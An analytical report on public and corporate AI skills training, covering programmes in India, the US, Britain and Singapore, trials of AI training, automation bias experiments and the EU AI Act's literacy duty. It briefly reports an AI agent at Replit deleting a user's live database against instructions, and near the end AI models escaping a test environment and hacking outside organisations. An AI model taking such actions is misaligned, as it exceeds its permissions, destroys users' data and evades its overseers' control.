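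The fourth phase of PMKVY, which includes the AI courses, has stricter identity checks. But the auditors looked at 945,000 of its certificates in October 2024 and found that more than 272,000 had no email address and over 308,000 had one that appeared more than once. The ministry told the auditors it would follow people for a year after they earned a certificate. In July 2026, however, the minister said the scheme does not monitor whether people find jobs, because it now aims to let trainees choose varied careers (IANS's *Nearly 1.11 crore candidates certified under PMKVY 1.0-3.0* (2026)). Without job figures, nobody can tell whether the 25,466 AI certificates led to work in AI.

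### American guidance

The United States began with schools when President Trump signed an executive order on AI education for young people on 23 April 2025. In July the Department of Education told schools and colleges how they could use federal grants for AI, and proposed favouring grant applications that involve AI. In August the Department of Labor encouraged states to use money from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main law that funds public job centres and training, to teach AI to young people and adults.

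The main addition in 2026 is a framework for AI literacy, which the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) sent to state agencies, job centres and community colleges in February. It covers how AI works, what it could be used for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly (Girdley, in *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy*). It also recommends that people learn by using AI in the context of their own work, and get help first if they lack basic digital skills. Both suggestions are sensible, and the second matters because a worker who struggles with email won't get much from a lesson on prompts.

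The framework is voluntary. It "doesn't create any new legal requirements" for employers, according to *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The European Union went further and wrote AI literacy into its AI Act. The American approach also relies on existing funds, so AI courses compete with other training. Suppose a job centre spends its $500,000 annual budget on 100 truck-driving courses at $5,000 each. If it moves a fifth of that money to AI courses, it trains 20 fewer drivers. That is worthwhile only if the AI courses help people more than a commercial driving licence would.

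Local control has advantages. A job centre knows which nearby employers are hiring, and it has no national headcount to meet, so it has less reason than India's training companies to enrol people just to raise its numbers. But one college can turn the framework into an afternoon workshop and another into a term-long course, which makes it hard to find out what the country as a whole has learned. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have set the largest American training targets.

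### Short courses for millions or long training for thousands

Most of these programmes serve people who need AI literacy or want to become AI specialists. Very few train frontier researchers.

| Programme | Length | People | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Skills Boost | 20 minutes to nine hours | Target of 10 million by 2030 | People who need AI literacy |
| India's PMKVY courses in AI | 200 to 600 hours in earlier phases | 25,466 certified | Junior specialists |
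| Singapore's AI apprenticeship | Nine months | Over 400 since 2018 | Specialists |
| IndiaAI fellowships | Part of a degree | About 680 awarded | Specialists, and a few future researchers |

India's 228 doctoral fellows are the largest group who might one day do frontier research. Singapore has awarded four fellowships to early-career researchers. A doctorate takes years, and graduates can move to a laboratory abroad that has more chips. Governments that want frontier researchers soon have to rely mainly on visas to bring them from abroad.

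Short courses look cheap because public budgets leave out the learners' time. If an hour of a British worker's time is worth £20, a nine-hour course for 10 million people would take up £1.8 billion worth of time, nine times the size of the government's fund. A twenty-minute course would take up about £67 million worth. Either could still be worthwhile. Someone who saves ten minutes a week after a nine-hour course gets the time back in about a year, if the saving is real and lasts.

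Long training programmes are hard to expand because they need the skilled people who are already scarce. If one engineer can supervise five apprentices, Singapore needs only ten engineers to train its 50 apprentices a year. A country that wanted to train 5,000 a year would need 1,000 engineers, who would then have less time to build AI. A programme can train its own teachers, as AI Singapore does by hiring 15% of its graduates. If all of them stayed and could supervise apprentices immediately, the number of supervisors would grow by 75% a year. Even then, going from 50 apprentices a year to 5,000 would take just over eight years.

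## Does training work?

The number of people who finish a course shows how much training took place, but not whether it did any good. People who sign up for a course on AI tend to be keener on AI than those who don't, so many would have used it more anyway. A randomized trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the training. Few such trials have tested training in the use of AI, and most are small. Researchers know more about training people for new jobs, because they have run trials of it for decades.

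### A short lesson for consultants

Most trials of generative AI test the technology rather than training in how to use it. They typically compare workers who have an AI tool with workers who have none, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes an early exception, a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, a second had GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well, given through videos and documents.

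Some of the consultants had to develop ideas for a new shoe, which GPT-4 was good at. It raised the quality of their work by 38% without the introduction and by 42.5% with it, so the introduction added little. The others had to work out which of a company's brands deserved more investment, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants found the right answer 84.5% of the time without AI, 70% with GPT-4 alone, and only 60% with both GPT-4 and the introduction.

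The lesson may have made people trust GPT-4 too much. But with two tasks and three groups, each group had only about 126 consultants, and a 10-point gap between groups of that size has a margin of error of about 12 points. So the training may have done no harm, though there is no sign that it protected anyone from GPT-4's mistakes. Today's models would probably solve the brand problem, but teaching people to get more out of AI still doesn't necessarily teach them when not to use it.

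### A training day at Gap

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, which compared two ways of teaching people to work with AI. The participants were 388 employees of the American clothing retailer Gap at a one-day training event, and all of them had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The researchers put them into 194 pairs and randomly assigned half of the pairs to each approach.

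Each pair first had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript.

Afterwards, each person worked alone on a reply to colleagues' worries about AI and privacy, jobs and energy use. Beforehand, the people who had used Copilot freely got standard training in its features and in how to phrase a request. Those who had followed the procedure learned to treat AI as a "thought partner". Their trainers compared it to a smart intern who needs background and feedback, and had them practise improving an answer over several rounds.

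| | Free use, then standard training | Set procedure, then partner training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score of the plans, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| People who handed in a reply | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score of the replies, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores, as a share of replies | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect scores, as a share of everyone in the group | 39% | 35% |

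Pairs in the procedure group produced fewer and worse plans. The AI model that marked the plans gave longer documents higher scores, and the procedure group's plans averaged 454 words, against 740 for the other group. Adjusting for length reduces the gap in scores from 5.0 points to 3.3. The gap would also be 3.3 if the pairs who produced nothing had written the best plans of all.

Time of day is harder to rule out, because everyone in the free-use group came in the morning and everyone in the procedure group in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that an afternoon slump would have to be about three times as large as the biggest in the research literature to explain the result. Technical trouble could also have contributed, since many afternoon pairs had difficulty connecting. But pairs who followed the procedure as intended averaged 12.5 points, hardly more than the 12.3 of those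 who never managed to meet. These results suggest that employers should test such a procedure before they impose it, although one day at one company can't show how people would do after a month of practice.

The evidence for partner training is much weaker. The average score, which Farach and colleagues had chosen as their main measure, did not differ significantly between the two groups. About 68% of all replies got full marks, which left little room for improvement, so after seeing the results they compared how often each group got a perfect score. Perfect scores were more common after partner training, but the difference is no longer statistically significant if the cut-off is lowered from 20 points to 17.

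Another reason for doubt is that when the table's last row includes people who handed in nothing, slightly fewer people in the partner-training group produced a perfect reply. This doesn't show that the training was harmful, since many had gone home or run out of time, perhaps because the afternoon's procedure had worn them out. But the apparent benefit could come entirely from who stayed to the end. Farach and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Both groups had some training, so the trial also can't show whether either kind was better than none.

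### Prompting and checking

Courses in AI literacy usually teach people to give AI clear instructions and to check its answers. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tested whether people who are good at this gain more from AI. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use anything except language models.

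The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average in the final test and the other group 48%, a difference of about two questions out of 28. Students who had higher grades or already knew more about the subject gained no more from ChatGPT than others did. Students who were better at prompting and checking gained significantly more. Beginners with this skill benefited most of all, while beginners without it benefited much less.

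This makes prompting and checking seem worth teaching, and Anand and Idan recommend that firms offer short training in it. However, they measured the skill without teaching it. Students who were already good at prompting may also have been more curious or more careful, traits that a short course may not change. The paper is also unclear about how the skill was measured. It lists the skill among those that students assessed for themselves, but later says the researchers inferred it from behaviour.

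Anand and Idan tried to help some of the beginners who used ChatGPT. One group got a list of the essential topics and a suggested order for studying them. They scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without the list, though the groups were so small that the gap could be due to chance. The list seemed to help most when students were bad at prompting. Another group had to study for four hours a day instead of three and scored 37%, so the extra time made no difference. A few notes on what to learn may therefore help more than a longer course, but only a larger trial could confirm it.

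Students who preferred to learn with AI were only slightly better at using it (a correlation of 0.26). If workers are similar, a voluntary course will miss some of the people who need it most, because they already like AI and see no reason to sign up.

### What does training add to access?

Giving people an AI tool can change how they work even if nobody trains them. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues report on a six-month trial with 6,000 office workers at many companies, half of whom received an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent three hours less on email each week, a fall of 25%. Averaged over everyone who received the tool, the saving was 1.4 hours. The ratio of the two figures suggests that only about half of the workers with access used it:

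$$\frac{1.4}{3} \approx 0.47$$

Training might help by getting the other half to start using the tool. But some of them may have had little email, so they wouldn't necessarily save three hours each. Dillon and colleagues also found that the tool mostly changed tasks that people could change on their own, not those that needed their colleagues to change too. A course for individuals is unlikely to change those shared tasks.

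In the start-up experiment by Kim and colleagues, firms that saw case studies earned more. This is the best evidence so far that a few weeks of teaching about AI can make a business more successful. The case studies added to substantial technical help, since both groups could attend a three-hour hands-on session every week, according to thinkingaides in *The Mapping Problem*.

A much larger trial, *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026), should show what short training does for ordinary employees. The registered experiment involves about 10,000 employees of a large European bank, probably BBVA, where three of the investigators work. It randomly assigns employees to receive short training sessions, emails that encourage them to use AI and suggest uses, both, or neither. The training and emails ran from 18 May to 14 June 2026, and the trial was due to end on 31 October. The investigators had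 published no results by early December.

With four groups, the researchers can test whether the emails make the training more effective. Suppose employees who get neither send 20 messages a month to the bank's AI tools, those who get only the emails send 23, those who get only the training send 26, and those who get both send 35. The emails alone add 3 messages and the training alone adds 6, so the two together would add 9 if neither affected the other. Instead they add 15, so each makes the other work better. If this happened, a firm that paid for training but sent no emails would be wasting part of its money.

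The main measure in the bank's trial is the number of messages that employees send to OpenAI's tools. OpenAI employs three of the investigators and has an obvious interest in more messages. But more messages don't necessarily mean better work, since an employee who learned to write one good instruction might send fewer. The investigators will also track whether people still use AI five to eight weeks later and ask them how much time it saves, but none of the registered outcomes measures the quality of the work.

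### Training for a particular industry

People can learn to use a chatbot in hours, but training for a new occupation usually takes weeks or months. The best evidence on this longer training comes from American programmes that prepare people on low incomes for jobs in one industry, such as health care or information technology. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four evaluations that covered eight such programmes and 6,465 people. In all four, the programmes screened applicants, and places were then assigned at random among the suitable ones.

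| Evaluation | Industries | Length of training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | IT, health care, manufacturing and others | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 11% in years 5 to 6 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three programmes | Computer repair, health care, construction and others | From 2 weeks | 29% | Not measured |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | One year, half of it an internship | 39% | 34% in year 5 |

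These gains come from comparing everyone who was offered a place, including those who dropped out, with everyone who wasn't, some of whom found training elsewhere. The effect on someone who completed the training is therefore probably larger. The fourth evaluation followed Project Quest, a programme in San Antonio that supports people through one to three years of college, mostly for health care jobs. Its gains also lasted, and researchers tracked them for eleven years.

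Results varied by provider. St. Nick's Alliance in New York, part of WorkAdvance, trained people to clean up environmental hazards and had little effect on their earnings. Per Scholas, which trains people for IT jobs, took part in two of the evaluations and raised earnings by 35% for people who started around 2004 and by 26% for those who started around 2012. The second result is reassuring because many promising programmes fail when they are tested again.

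Longer courses did not always bring larger gains. In Milwaukee, an association of employers and unions ran courses of two to eight weeks to meet specific requests from employers, and participants' earnings rose by at least 27%. A short course can evidently be enough if an employer has asked for it and is hiring.

### Why these programmes worked

Participants earned more mainly because they got better-paid jobs, not because more of them found work. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in the industry it had trained them for. It also helped participants earn qualifications that employers recognised. At Per Scholas, 54% of those offered a place on the programme earned a relevant certificate, compared with 8% of those who were not. Katz and colleagues suggest that firms provide too little of this training themselves, for the reason Becker gave.

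According to J-PAL's *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs*, the most effective programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, then trained them for recognised certificates in well-paid industries. Most also taught general workplace skills, helped people with problems that might make them drop out, and kept in touch with employers after placing trainees.

The programmes offered these ingredients together, so their effects are hard to separate. Screening alone can't explain the gains, because the people who didn't get a place had passed it too. Help with finding a job could explain more. But two of the WorkAdvance providers placed many people in jobs quickly at first, and later provided more training before placement. Katz and colleagues take the results of that change as suggestive evidence that the training itself mattered.

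The average gain would probably be smaller if a government opened the same courses to everyone, because these providers screened their applicants. Depending on the provider, applicants had to read and do mathematics at the level of a 12- to 16-year-old or have finished high school, and some had to pass a drug test. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which put off less motivated people.

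Part of the gain may also have come at other workers' expense. Suppose a programme trains 100 people for IT support jobs, and employers in the city have 100 such jobs to fill. If 60 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people who learned the work elsewhere, the programme has raised its students' pay but added only 40 workers. This matters less in a real shortage, because the jobs would have stayed empty without the programme.

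None of these programmes trained AI specialists. Per Scholas comes closest, with 15 weeks of IT training, but fixing a company's laptops is very different from building a machine-learning system. Singapore's AI apprenticeship is designed much like Year Up, so the American trials make its good results easier to believe. However, nobody has compared its apprentices with similar people who just missed a place.

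### Retraining people whose jobs AI can do

Most public retraining in the United States is less selective. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied whether training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act helps people from occupations that are highly "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do many of the tasks. Common examples among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to an interview published by Harvard University (2025).

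People were not randomly assigned to training, so Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with finding a job. Trainees from exposed occupations later earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. That is nearly $6,000 a year, or about 15% of trainees' previous average earnings of $40,000. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more.

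People who trained for another occupation highly exposed to AI gained about $1,040 per quarter, 29% less than those who pursued more general skills. But they weren't necessarily training for jobs in AI. Someone who trains as a payroll clerk, for example, may be moving into exposed work without learning anything about AI, so the smaller gain doesn't show that AI training doesn't pay.

The gain from training for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022 to 2024, according to a revised version of Hyman and colleagues' paper, which covers 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024. They attribute the rise mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. In the first version, they suggested instead that employers were short of workers in those years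 and were more willing to hire someone with a new certificate. If that is right, the gains will shrink when jobs are scarce, which is when laid-off workers most need retraining.

These figures may also be too high. In the first version, Hyman and colleagues included only people who had earnings in every quarter studied, which left out anyone who trained and remained unemployed. Caseworkers decide who may enter training, and they may favour people who seem likely to succeed for reasons that aren't in the records. The employment offices also recorded occupations for only 22% of the training periods, although people with and without this information were otherwise similar.

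### A less encouraging view of the same programme

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, came to a more pessimistic conclusion after examining 23 million records from the same federal programme. They gave each person a score between −1 and 1 that combines pay with how routine the person's work is, since routine work was the easiest to automate in the years they studied:

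$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{4}C + \tfrac{1}{4}M$$

Here $W$ is the improvement in pay, and $C$ and $M$ are the reductions in routine mental and routine manual work, each on a scale from −1 to 1. A person who returns to the same job at the same pay scores 0. The median score was 0.01, so by this measure the typical participant ended up almost where they had started. About 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

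The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5% of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's records had any retraining, and the rest mostly got help finding a job. The low score therefore mainly reflects how well job-search help worked. The study also had no comparison group, and finding a job at the old salary may be a good result if similar laid-off workers took pay cuts.

Still, Jacobs and Canedy cite randomized trials of earlier American training programmes that found no statistically significant gain in employment or earnings. Those trials cast serious doubt on the large gains that Hyman and colleagues estimate, because random assignment is more reliable than matching. The results may differ because training has improved since then or because employers have become more eager to hire. But they could also differ because caseworkers pick people who would have done well anyway.

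The federal programme lacks much of what made the industry programmes successful. It spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for around 200,000 people, or $2,500 each. Recipients choose from more than 75,000 courses without information that would let them compare results. About 40% end up in support jobs such as nursing assistant, which are easy to find but badly paid.

Apprenticeships had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's study, although they make up just 2% of the training. They succeed partly because an apprentice already has an employer, so they are a good model for AI specialists only if firms are willing to take on beginners. In Britain, most smaller firms aren't. Older people did worse than younger ones, and the study probably understates the difference because it leaves out anyone who never found work.

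### What nobody has tested

The case for longer training is strongest when it prepares selected people for particular jobs and employers help design it. Such a course can last a few weeks or a year, depending on the job. The evidence for open retraining programmes is mixed, and gains may depend on how badly employers need workers. The results of short courses in using AI are too weak to support a large budget, though teaching people where AI fits into their own business is a partial exception.

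No trial has tested whether training produces good AI specialists, or whether a course taken today is still useful after a year of new models. The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has measured whether mass courses such as Britain's increase the use of AI across a whole economy, let alone its output. There is some reason to hope they do, since Hyman and colleagues cite a survey of Danish workers in jobs highly exposed to ChatGPT, in which 43% named the need for more training as the biggest barrier to using it. But an offer of training did not predict AI use in the survey by Bick and colleagues.

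National statistics won't show whether training works, because AI use is rising so fast for other reasons. Suppose Britain trains 10 million workers and 5% of them start to use AI regularly because of the course. That is 500,000 people, or about 1.5% of the workforce. It would be a respectable result for a cheap course, but too small to notice within the overall rise.

A government could test whether its courses increase AI use by promoting them heavily in some towns a year before others, choosing the early towns at random. If firms in those towns used more AI at the end of the year than firms elsewhere, the courses would be the likely reason. Comparing towns would also capture the effect of trained workers teaching their colleagues, which comparing individuals would miss. Britain's courses are already online for everyone, but the government could still vary where it advertises them and where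 it sends trainers. A test with 200 towns and a few extra questions in an existing business survey would cost very little compared with the £200 million fund.

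## Is AI less safe when the people using it are untrained?

Preventing harm would be a reason to train people even if courses did nothing for output. An untrained worker might send a client a figure that a chatbot invented, paste customer records into a public tool, or give an AI program access to systems it doesn't need. A reviewer checking the AI's work might not recognise its mistakes. Surveys suggest that some of this behaviour is common, but there is far less evidence of the damage it does, and many of those who do it have had training.

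### What workers admit to

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Among employees, 66% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes. Some of this is harmless, such as using a chatbot's ideas for a colleague's leaving card without checking them.

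Over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. This is closer to a measure of harm, but the survey didn't ask how serious the mistakes were, and people also make mistakes without AI. In the same survey, 58% said AI had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions at their workplace, and 10% said it had made them worse.

Almost half admitted to putting company information, such as sales figures or customer details, into public AI tools. In 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company then banned such tools from its devices. A leak like this puts a firm at risk, but it does harm only if a competitor or criminal gets hold of the data. Most employees who use AI rely on free public tools, and only two in five say their employer has a policy on generative AI. An employer could prevent many of these leaks, even without training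 staff, by paying for a tool that keeps data confidential.

If untrained workers were the main problem, those with AI training should behave better. The survey gives a mixed answer:

| | With AI training | Without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI inappropriately or complacently, even if rarely | 63% | 46% |
| Engage critically with AI most of the time or always | 53% | 40% |

Trained employees check AI's work more often, yet more of them also admit to careless or forbidden uses. They use AI more, which gives them more chances to misuse it, but the difference remains after Gillespie and colleagues adjust for that. Training accounts for only about 3% of the variation in misuse, however, and trained people may also be better at recognising misuse and so more likely to admit it. High earners were the most likely to admit to misuse (70%), and they are unlikely to be the least skilled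 people in a firm.

Trust may explain part of the pattern. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, greater AI literacy goes with more critical engagement (a coefficient of 0.41), while greater trust in AI goes with less (−0.24). Suppose a course raises literacy by one point on the model's scale and trust by half a point. The predicted change in critical engagement is

$$0.41 \times 1 - 0.24 \times 0.5 = 0.29$$

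If the course raises trust by two points instead, the change is −0.07, and people check slightly less. These coefficients come from comparing people who answered one survey, in which employees rated their own AI literacy, so we can't tell from them what a course would do. But they are a reason to worry about courses that mainly build enthusiasm, which companies selling AI have an interest in providing.

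### Experts who follow wrong advice

Experiments can avoid the problem of self-reporting by measuring what people do when AI is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest, which tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting how to rate each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

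| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. This was experience in reading mammograms, not in using AI. A course in AI literacy can teach junior radiologists that software makes mistakes, but not how to recognise a wrong rating.

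Subject knowledge made less difference in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, both groups were wrong less often on the same questions and did not differ significantly from each other.

Citing sources can make an AI's wrong answer more convincing, even though it should also make the answer easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 dermatology physicians used an AI assistant that cited medical sources. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the assistant's answers.

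Physicians sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the assistant gave a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the assistant's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a citation. Still, these specialists had just read and rated the sources, which is more checking than most office workers do.

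An overseer can also do damage by rejecting good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants made decisions with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected advice that was correct. Richer interfaces made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong:

| | Simplest interface | Richest interface |
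|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions, at most | 62% | 67% |

The last row assumes that everyone who overrode wrong advice then found the right answer. Even on that assumption, people would have done better by accepting everything the AI suggested. A human check improves safety only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad, and training that only makes people more suspicious would lead them to reject more good advice as well as more bad.

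### How often wrong advice does harm

These experiments deliberately include many wrong answers, because otherwise researchers would have little to study. In ordinary work, the harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Call the share of wrong AI answers $e$, and let $a$ be the share of those that make somebody abandon a correct answer. The share of all decisions that wrong advice spoils is then

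$$H = e \times a$$

In a trial of software that helps pathologists diagnose lung disease, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 2.3%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 observations, so $a$ is 10% (12 of 120) and $H$ is about 0.2% (12 of 5,264). Improvements were more common than losses. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, 30% of the suggestions were wrong after the first ten images. Giving untrained users an accurate tool can therefore prevent more harm than training the users of a poor one.

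Accurate tools may make people less careful, though. Say an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but its users come to trust it so much that $a$ rises from 20% to 60%. Harmful errors still fall, from 2% of decisions to 1.2%, but by much less than the AI's error rate.

Another trial gave patients a chatbot that prepared them for an appointment with a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and doctors who didn't, and calls this "compelling evidence" that doctors weren't simply adopting its content. This is reassuring, but the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot. Neither trial tested untrained people, so the low rates of harm come from doctors who could already make the diagnosis themselves.

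### Permissions and security staff

A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if a person fails to catch it. AI agents can act on their own, so the permissions people give them matter more. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, despite instructions not to change anything. An experienced engineer would normally have given the agent a copy to work on. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit changed its product to keep test databases separate from live ones, which protects later customers even if they have never heard of the problem.

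A widely quoted statistic on permissions comes from a 2025 report on the cost of data breaches by IBM, which sells security products. The report studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. About 13% reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on who or what could access their AI. To judge whether missing controls raise the risk, we would need the same figure for firms whose AI wasn't breached. If 95% of them lacked such controls too, the comparison would show hardly any extra risk.

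Firms may lack people to set these permissions properly. ISC2, a professional body for security workers, estimated in 2024 that the world had 5.5 million of them and needed another 4.8 million. The 4.8 million is mostly an estimate of how many more workers organisations would need to be secure, not a count of vacancies, and the same study found that lack of budget was the most common reason for short staffing. The estimate also covers all security work, and nobody has worked out how many of the missing workers would deal with AI.

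Even without a reliable total, a shortage of skilled workers could cause harm by leaving AI tools unchecked. Suppose a bank has two people who can check new tools, and each check takes one of them a week. Together they can check about 90 tools a year, but departments ask for 150. Departments can wait for the other 60, which delays adoption, or install them unchecked. Staff who don't understand the risk are more likely to install unchecked tools.

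### The European Union's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act made AI literacy a legal duty for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. From 2 February 2025, both had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. The measures had to suit what these people already knew and how they used AI.

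In practice the duty was flexible. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a 2025 set of answers to common questions, said that employers did not have to test their staff or give them certificates. If employees used ChatGPT to write advertisements, their employer had to tell them about risks such as hallucination, when a chatbot makes something up. But just asking staff to read the instructions might not be enough.

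The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the duty from 27 July 2026, six days before national authorities were due to start enforcing it. Firms must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and national governments must help them, partly by publishing practical examples. The stated reason is that the stricter duty did not suit every firm and especially burdened small ones. A firm that offers a reasonable course can now more easily argue that it has complied, even if its staff learn little.

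The Act set no specific fine for breaking Article 4 (Cabral, 2025), but member states could set their own penalties (Data Protection Report, 2025). The European Commission said a penalty would be more likely if poor training had led to an incident.

The amending law created an exception by letting the EU's AI Office fine companies it supervises directly for breaking any applicable part of the Act, including parts for which the Act sets no specific fine. These include companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. So a laboratory that offers a chatbot built on its own model could face an EU fine for neglecting its staff's AI literacy, while an insurer whose clerks use that chatbot would generally face only national penalties.

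The rules on overseeing high-risk systems are stricter. These are systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, their design must allow overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. Deployers must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority", according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

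| | Article 4 before the change | Article 4 now | Oversight of high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have skills | Staff who deal with any AI system | The same | People assigned to oversee the system |
| What firms must do | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support learning | Assign people who are competent and trained |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

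The requirement for competent overseers fits the experiments better than a general duty to teach AI literacy, because it concerns a particular person doing a particular job. But awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, and the law doesn't define how well an overseer must spot mistakes. For some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match. Two reviewers who each miss half of the errors would together miss only a quarter if their mistakes were independent, but they will probably make many of the same mistakes because both see the same AI suggestion.

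The amending law postponed the requirement for competent overseers but did not change its wording. The earlier date in the table applies to uses such as hiring, and the later one to AI in regulated products. The rules mostly exempt systems already in use by the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly. A company that installs a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the Act requiring a competent overseer. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

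### Would slower adoption be safer?

When too few people know how to use AI safely, it is arguably better for AI to spread slowly. A shortage of specialists delays projects, which gives lawmakers time to write rules and firms time to learn from other people's mistakes. Institutions do need this time. The European Union, for example, said its AI rules were harder to follow than expected partly because technical standards were late and national preparations were slow. If a hospital can't find an engineer until 2029, it will install its system after the oversight rules begin.

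The opposing argument is that firms adopt AI despite the shortage and do it badly. At the bank with two security reviewers, slower adoption is safer only if the bank doesn't use the 60 unchecked tools until the reviewers have checked them. A shortage might even hold back careful firms more than careless ones, because only the careful firms wait for an expert.

The evidence favours the second argument about how firms behave, at least for tools that need no engineer. AI use in the EU has grown quickly even though hesitant firms cite missing expertise about as often as before. Workers have also adopted free chatbots faster than their employers have written policies. The first argument is stronger for systems that specialists must build, because a firm without an engineer may not have such a system at all.

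It is much less certain that a shortage increases the total amount of harm. Eurostat's survey implies that plentiful expertise would raise AI use from 20% of EU firms to at most 28%. More firms would then have the chance to do damage, so total harm would fall only if the average harm per firm fell by more than

$$1 - \frac{20}{28} \approx 29\%$$

If AI use rose only to 24%, harm per firm would have to fall by more than 17%. The experiments suggest that expertise could reduce harm by either less or more than these figures. When the AI was wrong, tutors made 13% fewer errors than the public. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by 39% less among very experienced radiologists than among inexperienced ones. But the tutors and the very experienced radiologists had subject expertise that no short AI course provides. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of wider use, which could justify somewhat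 more total harm.

No study cited here compares the damage AI does at firms with and without skilled staff, so these figures remain rough. Data-protection authorities already collect reports of data breaches, and could start to fill this gap at low cost by asking whether an AI tool was involved, who had approved its permissions, and whether the person using it had any training. They would also need the same information from firms that had no breach, because otherwise their figures would lack a comparison group, as IBM's 97% does.

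## Are there enough people to test, audit and regulate AI?

Employers can check what an AI system produces, but hardly any can find out whether the underlying model would help someone attack a power grid. That work falls to government testers, private auditors and safety researchers, who are far outnumbered by the specialists who install AI. The need for them became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

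### How many people the regulators have

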